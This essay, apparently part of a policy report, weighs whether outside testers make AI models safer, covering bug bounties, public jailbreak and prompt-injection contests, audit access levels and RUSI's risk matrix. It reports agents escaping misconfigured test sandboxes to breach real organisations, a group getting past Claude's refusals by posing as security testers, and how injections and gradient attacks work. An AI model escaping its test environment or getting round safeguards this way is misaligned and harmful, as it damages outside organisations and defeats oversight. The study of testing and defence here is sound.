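Governments have begun to treat control inside AI companies as a separate problem. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of controls on internal use and containment separately from the need for stronger safeguards before an irreversible release. In November 2026, Australia said it would require AI companies to report immediately when their models misbehave, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached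 government website*. OpenAI could comply with this rule for agents on its own servers, but the developer of an open model could report only what its users chose to tell it. A similar duty for open models would therefore have to fall on the organisations that run the copies.

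## The argument that more testers make models safer

Hugging Face noticed the break-in by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. People who favour wide access to AI models think this is typical. They argue that outsiders notice things a developer misses, so giving more outsiders access will make a model safer. Brammer accepts a version of this argument, that outside scrutiny and red-teaming could lead to more secure systems.

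Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

1. Wider access brings more testers, with more varied skills.
2. These testers find more flaws.
3. They report the flaws to the developer.
4. The developer can fix them.
5. The fixes reach the people who use the model.
6. Attackers gain less from the same access than defenders do.

The argument needs all six. For example, if testers find a flaw that nobody can fix, the main result is that more people know about it. There is good evidence that outsiders take part and find flaws, but much weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, especially once people have downloaded a model.

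### Who turns up to test

Software companies have decades of experience with outside testers, and many run bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting security flaws. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, studied the reports for two web browsers, Firefox and Chromium (the open-source project behind Google Chrome). Outsiders submitted 48 per cent of Chromium's valid reports (12,221 of 25,358) and 30 per cent of Firefox's. They also tended to find different types of flaw from the companies' own staff.

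Access does not by itself create testers. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails tests very little, and someone who downloads a model usually wants to build a product with it. Bounty programmes get reports because they offer money or reputation, and even then interest fades. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examined 35 programmes on the platform HackerOne and found that, on average, the rate of discoveries fell in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. A programme ten times as old therefore gets about 40 per cent as many discoveries a week, although flaws found later earn higher rewards on average. The remaining flaws are harder to find, and testers leave for newer programmes where easy ones remain.

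AI models probably have the same problem. Developers release new ones every few months, and a tester who wants quick results or publicity will choose the latest. But many people keep using older models, including downloaded copies that no developer will retire.

### What a thousand testers can find

Suppose each tester independently has a probability p of finding a particular flaw. The chance that n testers all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 per cent, an internal team of 30 has a 26 per cent chance of finding the flaw, and a public test with 1,000 testers has a chance of over 99.9 per cent.

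The assumption that testers find flaws independently is doubtful. Testers read the same research, swap tips and begin with whatever worked on the last model. Suppose that their shared methods cannot find half of all flaws, and that each tester has a 2 per cent chance of finding any given flaw in the other half. The average chance per tester is still 1 per cent, but a large enough crowd would miss at least half of the flaws instead of finding nearly all of them.

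| Number of testers | Chance of finding a flaw if testers are independent | Chance if half of all flaws are beyond their shared methods |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 23% |
| 300 | 95% | 50% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

The shared methods make little difference to the small team, but they prevent the crowd from finding more than half of the flaws, however large it gets. If a second kind of tester could find the other half, 30 people of each kind would have a 45 per cent chance of finding a given flaw, compared with 35 per cent for 60 people of the same kind. A developer that has already let in several hundred security researchers would therefore do better to add some chemists or fraud investigators than another thousand security researchers.

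The browser data also suggest that a 1 per cent chance of each tester finding a typical flaw is far too high. Outsiders who reported flaws in the stable version of Chromium, the one ordinary people use, numbered 1,297. If each had had a 1 per cent chance of finding each flaw, the average flaw would have been found about 13 times. Atefi and colleagues found that someone else independently rediscovered only about 9 per cent of these flaws. Part of the reason is that nobody can rediscover a flaw once it has gone, and the 1,297 were not all looking at the same time. Even so, many flaws must be very hard to find. If each tester has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a flaw, 1,000 independent testers will still all miss it about nine times out of ten.

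Maillart and colleagues are more hopeful about crowds. Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in a given programme, but twice as many researchers went with more than twice as many bugs. They take this as support for a theory that every tester has a slightly different mix of skills and habits, and so tries things that nobody else would. This is plausible, but big, complicated products probably attract more researchers and also have more bugs to find, which would produce the same pattern.

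### Public tests of AI models

Developers and governments have tried crowd testing of AI models several times. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, about 2,200 people took turns testing eight language models. The event showed that large numbers of people would do this work, but each session lasted less than an hour, and the models are long out of date.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to get past its classifiers, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. By Anthropic's count, 339 people took part over about a week. Four got through all eight stages, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In an earlier test, 183 invited participants had spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding one. Between the two tests, however, Anthropic had changed the filters to block fewer harmless requests, which may have made them easier to beat.

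The largest of these exercises by number of attempts ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The security company Gray Swan organised it with sponsorship from AISI and several AI developers, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated situations, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models, some not yet released, and every model broke its rules repeatedly.

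Gray Swan held a smaller competition in late 2025 on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers succeeded against all 13 models. An attack generally counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its answer to the user showed no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates probably overstate the danger of a typical real attack, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

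| Exercise | People | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2023 | about 2,200 | over 17,000 conversations | about 2,700 |
| Anthropic's classifiers, February 2025 | 339 | over 300,000 chats | four people passed all stages |
| Gray Swan and AISI, March–April 2025 | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 |

A count of successful attacks can overstate the number of flaws, because many attacks may exploit the same one. In the last competition, 63 of the successful attacks were nearly identical, and together they worked in 21 situations and on nine models. A developer could have stopped all 63 by fixing the weakness behind them, but blocking them one by one might have left that weakness in place.

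Successes in that competition also rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign of slowing. Maillart and colleagues found that discoveries in software bug bounties do slow over time. One likely reason is that software companies repair flaws as reports come in, whereas participants in a short contest can keep using a weakness that works. The steady rate is therefore good evidence that a determined attacker would have kept succeeding, but weak evidence of how many separate flaws the models had.

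A few people did much of the best work. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked in at least three situations with only small changes of wording, and four of the five each came from a single person. The formula should be read with this in mind, because it treats all testers as equally able. If ten people in a crowd of 1,000 make most of the important finds, the other 990 add little, and the benefit of opening the contest to everyone is that it attracts those ten. Seger and colleagues suggest that developers use bounties partly to find such people, and then hire the best participants for deeper testing.

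Adding many testers can also reveal very little that is new. An early OpenAI contest for ChatGPT, with prizes worth $20,000 in API credit, received more than 1,500 submissions. According to Seger and colleagues, OpenAI said that few of these went beyond what its own red teams had found, although it did learn which kinds of attack people try most often.

### What developers did with the results

It is harder to find out what anyone repaired. Gray Swan gave each developer in its late-2025 competition the attacks on that developer's own models and on the open-weight ones, and gave AISI and CAISI the complete data. The developers could use these attacks to train better models, but sharing them doesn't show whether they did.

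Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, and 45 per cent of them worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 per cent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. This shows that a developer can make a new model much more resistant than the last one. However, the competition's results can't explain much of the improvement, because Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, at about the time of the competition. Google may have learned from earlier public tests or from its own staff.

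Other results are less encouraging. Researchers had already widely discussed two of the three approaches that succeeded most often in that competition, so years of knowing about these weaknesses had not eliminated them. The spring competition had found little connection between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, which suggests that improving models' capabilities will not by itself solve the problem. It also found that attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, particularly those from the same developer.

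If many models share a weakness, a tester who finds it in one may help to protect them all, but an attacker can also use it against them all. In the later competition, the 44 tested attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

### Did any of this need released weights?

Participants in these exercises did not need a model's weights. At DEF CON, in Anthropic's test and in both Gray Swan competitions, they typed into an interface while the model ran elsewhere. The late-2025 competition included four open-weight models, but participants used them through the same web page as the closed ones, and each model had a random name to hide its identity. A developer can therefore get thousands of outside testers and more than a million attempts while keeping the ability to change the model,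 its filters or its terms.

The spring competition is an especially good example because some of the models were not yet public. If testers find a flaw at that stage, the developer can correct it before any customer uses the model. Such testing would be just as useful for an open-weight model if it took place before the developer published the weights.

A contest is less useful once a model's weights are public. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American company Reflection has entered its open-weight model Beam in a three-week Gray Swan bug bounty, which it is helping to pay for. One stated aim is to improve "future models and safeguards". That aim is realistic, since Reflection could use the results to train its next model but could not change copies of Beam that people had already downloaded.

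The strongest reason to want weights is that testers can't find everything through a chat window. Some abilities appear only after fine-tuning, and researchers who study a model's internal workings need access to its weights. Open weights have also helped researchers find flaws in closed models. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers in 2023 used two open models to develop an automated method for breaking safeguards that also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. Because the researchers published the method, the developers of the closed models could start work on a defence. A criminal group with the same open models could have made the same discovery and kept it secret.

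### Whether testers report what they find

Contests largely solve the problem of reporting, because the organisers run the models, record every attempt and pay for successes. The spring competition's prize money averaged less than $3 per successful attack, though it was not shared equally. Participants were attacking simulated mailboxes and shops, so a success was worth nothing outside the contest. A flaw in a real bank's assistant could be worth a great deal, so its finder might be tempted to sell it. Maillart and colleagues mention that software researchers face a similar temptation to sell on the black market.

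Outside a contest, the developer of a hosted model may notice a flaw in its records even if nobody reports it, but the developer of a downloaded model learns of the flaw only if the finder reports it. An academic usually will, because publishing is part of the job. A business that built its product on the model may stay quiet to avoid embarrassment. Seger and colleagues point out that someone who likes what the flaw lets them do has a reason to keep it secret.

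A reported flaw in an open model also creates a dilemma about whether to publish it. Gray Swan published 95 attacks from the late-2025 competition, choosing ones that had worked on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen but not on any closed model. This limited the risk to users of closed models. People who run Qwen can use the attacks to test their defences, but attackers can also use them against those people.

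### Why a model is harder to fix than a program

The belief that many testers make a product safer comes largely from open-source software, where Eric Raymond summed it up as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In a typical case, an outsider reads the code and notices that the program never checks the length of an entered password. A programmer adds the check at that line, runs some tests and releases an update, and anyone can then confirm that the flaw is gone.

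Seger and colleagues base their comparison of models with software on five questions from Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. Could attackers have got the knowledge anyway? Can attackers and defenders understand and apply it? Will many people help to look for solutions? Do good solutions exist? How hard is it to get them to everyone who needs them? For ordinary software, most of the answers favour publication. Attackers can often find its flaws without help, so they gain little from publication, while a fix usually removes the flaw completely and can reach most users through automatic updates.

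AI models do worse, mainly on the last two questions. When a model gives dangerous advice or obeys instructions hidden in an email, the developer usually can't fix it by correcting a line of code. The behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, and researchers don't yet understand models well enough to say which ones to change. The developer can train the model further on examples of better behaviour, but this tends to make the bad behaviour rarer without removing it. Some biases come from the training data, and it may be impossible to remove all of them.

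The comparison still holds for some flaws. A chatbot contains ordinary software, such as the code that handles logins or displays answers, and a fault there is as easy to repair as in any other program. Seger and colleagues call these discrete bugs. With an open release, a user can fix such a bug and send the fix to the developer. But this is a reason to publish the software around a model, and does little to support publishing the weights.

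Software companies are also slower to fix flaws than the ideal case suggests. Flaws in the stable version of Chromium took an average of 81 days to fix after the first report, and those in Firefox took 74 days. Many users of open-source software then fail to install the fix, often because they don't know they need it or because the new version doesn't work with their other programs. People who run downloaded models will have the same problems.

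Users may also not want the fix, and this is where the comparison with software fails most badly. A browser security update protects the person who installs it, but a model safety update often makes the model refuse requests it used to carry out. Seger and colleagues give the example of someone who uses an image generator to make nude art and so has a reason to keep the old version.

Whether a fix works for an open model therefore depends on who the flaw harms. Suppose a law firm runs a downloaded model that reads its emails, and testers discover that a hidden instruction can make it forward confidential documents. The flaw harms the firm, so it will want the corrected version. It can also protect itself without one, for instance by requiring a lawyer's approval before the model sends anything. Dziemian and colleagues recommend restrictions of this kind because better training alone has not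 stopped these attacks. Now suppose the testers discover that the same model will write convincing fake invoices. A fraudster benefits from that flaw, so he will keep the old copy.

More testers can make an open-weight model considerably safer for its honest users, even after release, but they do very little to stop people misusing it. With a hosted model they can help with both, because the developer can correct the only version, and anyone who wants to misuse it has to use the corrected version or find another model.

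### Attackers can use the same formula

The same formula applies to attackers. If 200 attackers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of finding a flaw, the probability that at least one finds it is 87 per cent. Wider access increases the number of both testers and attackers, so its effect on safety depends on who finds a flaw first and what happens after they find it.

Suppose that 1,000 testers and 50 attackers, all equally skilled and hard-working, are searching for the same flaw in a model. The chance that a tester finds it first is 1,000/1,050, or 95 per cent. But if the model has 100 such flaws, attackers will find about five of them first, and they may need only one. The real odds could be worse, because testers and attackers don't look for the same things. Atefi and colleagues found significant differences between the flaws that bounty hunters report and those that attackers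 exploit, and they recommend paying hunters more to look for the second kind.

Finding a flaw first helps only if the fix arrives before an attacker finds it too. In the stable version of Chromium, other bug hunters rediscovered about 9 per cent of flaws, and a flaw stayed open for an average of 81 days. If all the rediscoveries happened before the flaws were fixed, and the rate stayed constant, hunters would rediscover about a third of unrepaired flaws within a year and about 70 per cent within three years. This calculation is very rough, and it concerns people who report flaws rather than those who exploit them. But it shows how the chance that someone else has found a flaw grows until the flaw is fixed, and a flaw in a downloaded model stays there for as long as anyone keeps the file.

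Attackers who download a model can also experiment on it unobserved for as long as they like. For many kinds of misuse they don't need a jailbreak, because they can train the refusals away, so fixing the jailbreaks that testers find doesn't stop them.

Open weights do not always favour attackers. A bank that runs an open model can study it as closely as a criminal can and build its defences around what it finds. When the bank is the target, the side with more skilled people and more time may well win, and a large bank has plenty of both. The premise that attackers gain less than defenders is most believable for flaws in a model the defender runs, and least believable when attackers run the model themselves.

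### Abilities that nobody foresaw

Testers sometimes also discover that a model can do something its developer never expected. Brammer lists this in her table as capability overhang. One of her examples is a user who got ChatGPT to imitate a complete computer, with files and a command line. People have also found new ways of writing prompts that make a model noticeably better at its work, sometimes many months after its release.

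Brammer's working group judged, without a count, that third parties make most of these discoveries, usually with models that people outside the company can use. This is plausible, since a popular model has millions of users and its developer has at most a few thousand staff. It may also reflect which discoveries become public, because a company that finds a surprising ability internally doesn't have to tell anyone. The judgement therefore shows only that a great deal remains to be found when a model is released, not that outsiders are better than insiders at finding it.

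In her table, Brammer counts these discoveries as a risk that grows with access, but in her conclusion she counts outside scrutiny as a benefit of access. The two are the same activity, since someone who examines a model for flaws may also uncover a dangerous ability. According to Brammer, the risk depends on how likely an unexpected ability is to appear, how likely it is to lead to harm, and whether the developer can identify and limit it before harm occurs. The third factor matters most in determining whether a discovery counts as scrutiny or as danger, because it is the only one that the form of release directly controls.

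Suppose a tester finds that a chat model is unexpectedly good at finding weaknesses in the software that hospitals use. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the tester can report this privately. The developer can then make people safer by blocking such requests for most customers, checking its records for anyone who has already made them, and letting the makers of the hospital software use the model to find and fix the weaknesses. If the weights are already public, the tester can still warn the software makers, who can still use the model to fix the weaknesses. But anyone else who hears about the discovery can use the model too, and the developer can't stop them. The balance of good and harm then depends on whether hospitals install the fixes before criminals exploit the weaknesses.

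Discovering a harmless ability, by contrast, is useful at every level of access. A prompt that makes a model better at explaining algebra, for example, will spread faster if more people can use the model. Brammer herself notes that developers may welcome such surprises because they suggest new products.

Her grades for the most closed models are hard to reconcile with her group's own conclusion. She rates the risk as low for a model that only its developer can use, because the developer can identify and manage any unexpected ability. But if outsiders make most of the discoveries, such a model's unexpected abilities are the least likely to be found. The low grade is reasonable for an unused model but understates the risk of one that the developer uses, as OpenAI did with the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

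The low grade for hosted models is easier to defend if the developer actually monitors how people use the model. The developer can then learn what a large and varied group of users discovers while it can still act on those discoveries.

People discover more about a model when they can download it, since they can fine-tune it and combine it with tools that the developer never tried. Fine-tuning can also create abilities that the model lacked when the developer tested it, so even thorough testing before release can't rule them out. Some users will report what they find, and the developer can consider those reports when deciding whether to publish the weights of its next model.

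## What access outside testers need, and what it risks

Participants in the public contests typed prompts and read the answers. That is enough to show that a model can fail, but testers need deeper access to learn why it fails or whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability. Deeper access also increases what a thief could steal, so developers and testers disagree about how much testers need.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

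**Black-box access** lets a tester only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. The tester can find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a certain poison when asked in a certain way, but not whether a wording they haven't tried would work. Suppose a tester sends 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and gets no harmful answer. The true failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, because a model that failed that often would pass such a test about 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, customers sending 100 million similar prompts a day would get 30,000 harmful answers. Attackers don't choose their prompts at random, so the test is even weaker evidence about deliberate misuse.

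**Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next fragment of text. This can show how close the model came to a different answer. Suppose the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting its reply with "Sure" instead of a refusal. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 99 per cent chance of seeing only refusals, but one who can read the probabilities can see the risk immediately. The probabilities don't show which computations inside the model produce the refusal.

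**White-box access** lets a tester inspect a model's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) and fine-tune the model. The tester can fine-tune a copy to find out whether a suppressed ability comes back, but can't learn from the weights whether the developer's own staff had warned about that ability and been overruled.

To answer that question, the tester needs documents. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call this outside-the-box access, which includes the training data, source code, notes on method and results of the developer's own tests.

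### Why queries alone may not be enough

Casper and colleagues argue that an audit based only on queries can't be rigorous. Queries can prove that a flaw exists, but no finite number of them can rule flaws out. They also don't show which part of a system produced an answer. A refusal, for example, may come from the model or from a filter around it, and the filter wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the weights. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to pass the test without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match how it produced those answers.

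White-box access makes the search for flaws much faster. A tester wants an input that produces a harmful output. With the model's weights, one calculation gives the gradient, which shows how a small change in each part of the input would affect the chance of a harmful output. A tester without the weights has to estimate the gradient by changing one number in the input at a time and querying the model again. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so a simple estimate takes that many extra queries for each step of the search. Gradients are harder to apply to text, because a word can't change slightly, but researchers can still use them to decide which words to try replacing.

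Internal states can also provide evidence that a flaw is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model flatters conservative and liberal users in different ways. If the auditor can only query the model, they have to try many conversations and look for a difference, but with access to the activations they can test whether a simple program can predict the user's politics from them. If the program can't, the model is less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a better program might succeed and the tools for interpreting models are still imperfect.

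| Research | Least access needed |
|---|---|
| Standard test questions, handwritten jailbreaks, attacks developed on another model | Black-box |
| Attacks guided by the model's output probabilities | Grey-box |
| Gradient-based attacks, study of internal states, fine-tuning | White-box, or a remote equivalent |
| Checks of training data, source code and development methods | Outside-the-box |

The "remote equivalent" matters for the debate about open weights because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a tester could run any white-box analysis on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. The developer could also let testers practise on a mock model and then run the finished analysis on the real one, or have them work on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who make similar visits to nuclear sites. None of these methods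 is completely secure. A request that looks harmless, such as one for the products of weights and activations, might let a tester reconstruct the weights, so somebody has to decide whether to allow disputed requests.

Outside testers can study a model in depth without the developer publishing its weights, but they need the developer's cooperation. As of early 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no outside audit of a leading closed model that had gone beyond queries and limited documentation.

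*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, which lets auditors only query a model, works for any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system behaves in practice. The paper therefore treats it as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when an auditor needs more. This position is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say. How much access an auditor needs depends on the purpose of the audit. An auditor can test a recruitment tool for bias by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, but has to fine-tune a model to judge whether it is safe to release for download, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

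Both sides of this argument have a stake in the outcome. Several of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models. Google, which would have to open its systems to auditors, told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

### What gets in the way of independent testing

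Even researchers who only need to query a model can have trouble doing so. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined six developers of closed models and interviewed outside researchers.

**Account bans.** To a developer, a safety researcher trying to get a forbidden answer looks the same as a criminal doing so. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often, and it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether the generator copied copyrighted images, without giving refunds. Suspensions seem to have been rare overall, but a researcher who loses an account may also lose the means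 to do other work.

**Legal threats.** Midjourney warned users in its terms that if their copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". American law also lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or get round technical protection of copyrighted works. Harrington and Vermeulen think a researcher who only types prompts into a legitimate account has arguably just broken a contract, partly because the Supreme Court decided in 2021 that people who are allowed to access information don't break the anti-hacking law by using it for an improper purpose. But no court had settled the question for AI testing, and a researcher without a legal department may not want to risk the lawsuit that settles it.

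Cost is another obstacle. If a researcher sent 10,000 prompts 100 times each, and the answers averaged 1,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens, the answers alone would cost $10,000. Some developers subsidise researchers, but they choose whom to support. Applications also take time. In 2024 they took about four weeks at Anthropic and four to six weeks at OpenAI.

A hosted model can also change between experiments. Google and OpenAI, for example, each added a hidden step that rewrote users' requests to an image generator so that the pictures would show more diverse people. A researcher who measured bias before and after such a change would get different results from what seemed to be the same model. Google did offer fixed versions of its Gemini language models with published end dates, which partly solves the problem, but developers rarely disclosed changes to the filters around a model.

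These obstacles affect what researchers study. Longpre and colleagues found that much of the independent testing concentrated on OpenAI's models, which were popular and loosely policed, and on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run without risking account suspension, an advantage of open weights. This concentration means that outsiders may know least about the models whose developers are least welcoming. The evidence comes mostly from conversations among researchers who had chosen to do this work, so it can't show how many others stayed away.

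### Legal protection for researchers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows published rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and usually keeping the details confidential for 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend these testers' accounts, and would restore any it had suspended by mistake. Neither promise would protect against criminal prosecution, so a researcher testing whether a model produces illegal images could still be prosecuted.

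Criminals could claim to be researchers. GTG-1002, the group that used Claude for espionage, got past Claude's refusals by claiming to do security testing. A legal safe harbour largely avoids this problem because protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards, rather than on who they say they are. The threat of a lawsuit also did little to deter anonymous hackers in the first place.

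The technical safe harbour is riskier, since an account that a developer hesitates to suspend would be valuable to an attacker. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility if those researchers misuse their access. That would help, though it would exclude some of the unaffiliated people who do well in public contests.

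OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, but left the scope somewhat unclear. By August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of the six in the Mozilla study with an explicit safe harbour for security research, and it was unclear whether any developer's covered reports of unsafe model behaviour. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a later OpenAI programme that vets cybersecurity researchers and gives them more permissive models. It also cites the EU's 2025 code of practice, whose signatories promise outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", though the code doesn't define "sufficient". These changes mainly help testers whom a developer has approved, and do less for those who test uninvited.

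### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues wrote their study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, government and civil society, mainly in three online workshops between October and December 2025. They considered only closed models, and only evaluators who don't work for a regulator or the police.

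The study's matrix rates the security risks of different types of access. The summary counts six types of access and seven risks, but the matrix has eight rows for access and eight columns for risks. The extra column is for weaponisation, which the study treats as a result of the other risks. A dash means the experts gave no rating.

| Access for the evaluator | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
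|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| System settings | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
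| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and outside connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Capability reconstruction means learning enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model. Lingering access is access that still works after the evaluation ends. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that type of access. It doesn't measure how likely the attack is or how much damage it would do.

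Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals ("write access") is the most dangerous type of access. It has four "high" ratings in the risk matrix, twice as many as any other type. An evaluator with write access, or a thief using the evaluator's password, could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase triggers. If the altered model reached the public, every user would be exposed. Hurel and colleagues consider queries and evaluation data the least risky, which is hard to reconcile with the matrix because each has one "high" rating and system settings have none.

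The matrix's "high" rating for jailbreaks through queries applies to the access itself, not to what an outside evaluator gains over everybody else. Any paying customer can try to jailbreak a public model, so giving an evaluator the same access adds almost no risk. The risk is greater if the model is unreleased or if the developer has switched off its safeguards for the test, but the matrix doesn't distinguish these cases from ordinary public access.

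To see how the ratings lead to precautions, suppose a biosecurity group asks to fine-tune an unreleased model, to find out whether training can bring back suppressed knowledge of dangerous viruses. This is write access, so the developer would go along the third row:

- **Jailbreak (high):** The group fine-tunes the model in a sandbox, during a limited period, and agrees in advance how to disclose what it finds.
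- **Weaponisation (high):** The developer vets the group and limits its access to what the test requires. The group must report any dangerous ability within a set number of hours.
- **Lingering access (high):** The group's credentials expire automatically, and the developer works through a checklist when the test ends.
- **Model theft (medium):** The weights stay in a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that lets programs use data without exporting it. The developer logs each session, and the group agrees to destroy its data afterwards.
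- **Accidental exposure and stolen credentials (medium):** Staff get security training and log in with hardware keys, and each side must tell the other about a breach.

The remaining "high" rating is for model manipulation, but the study's table of controls has no row for it. This is a serious omission because manipulation is the main reason write access is so dangerous. The sandbox solves much of the problem if the group works on a separate copy of the model, which the developer should then delete and never build a product on.

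Most of these controls are standard computer security, which suggests that developers could safely grant more access than they do. But large consultancies can afford them more easily than university laboratories, so strict requirements could reduce the variety of testers.

Google funded the study, and its interest in protecting its models may have encouraged the focus on the risks of sharing them. However, the study also argues for more outside evaluation and makes developers solely or jointly responsible for every control. The shortage of evidence is a bigger weakness, since the experts set the ratings by judgement and few of the incidents cited involved evaluators. The closest is the leak of LLaMA in 2023, after Meta had sent the weights to approved researchers. That case supports keeping weights on the developer's servers, but it is little evidence against letting testers study them there.

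### When a test harms outsiders

RUSI's matrix covers harm from people who misuse an evaluator's access and from people who make mistakes. Hurel and colleagues mention that the model itself could also misbehave, but they mostly leave this risk aside. It became the most visible danger of testing in the summer of 2026.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, and Anthropic found a similar problem in its own tests. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Claude models reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off, then got into the real systems of outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. In one case, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious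 software package that ran on 15 systems.

In a hacking test, a model is supposed to break into systems. If the test environment is connected to the internet by mistake, the model may treat a real company as part of the exercise and do damage without any hidden motive. In RUSI's terms, the dangerous access here is to tools and outside connections. That row of the matrix has only two ratings, fewer than any other, because the columns don't include accidents of this kind.

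More testers mean more test environments, and more chances to set one up wrongly. If each of 50 organisations had a 1 per cent chance of leaving a connection open, there would be a 39 per cent chance that at least one did. This is a reason to run hacking tests in a few well-built environments that many testers can share. Someone should also watch the network traffic and be able to stop the test, because the first sign of trouble may be a connection to an address that isn't on the list of targets. Testing a chatbot for bias needs none of this, because the model has no tools that could affect anyone outside the test.

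### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators at Anthropic will have access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. This goes beyond white-box access to a finished model because evaluators can also see the decisions that produced it.

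The last of those tasks is hard because many commitments are too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, most of them drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Phrases such as "may consider" were common, and an evaluator can't show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. Seven of the twelve policies scored zero for internal audit, so outside evaluators at those companies may be standing in for an internal audit system instead of checking an existing one.

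Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, a part of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calling for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture doesn't seem to meet the second condition, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since the previous December. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its work. Wanting to keep a valuable partner could make Accenture lenient, though that doesn't mean its findings are wrong.

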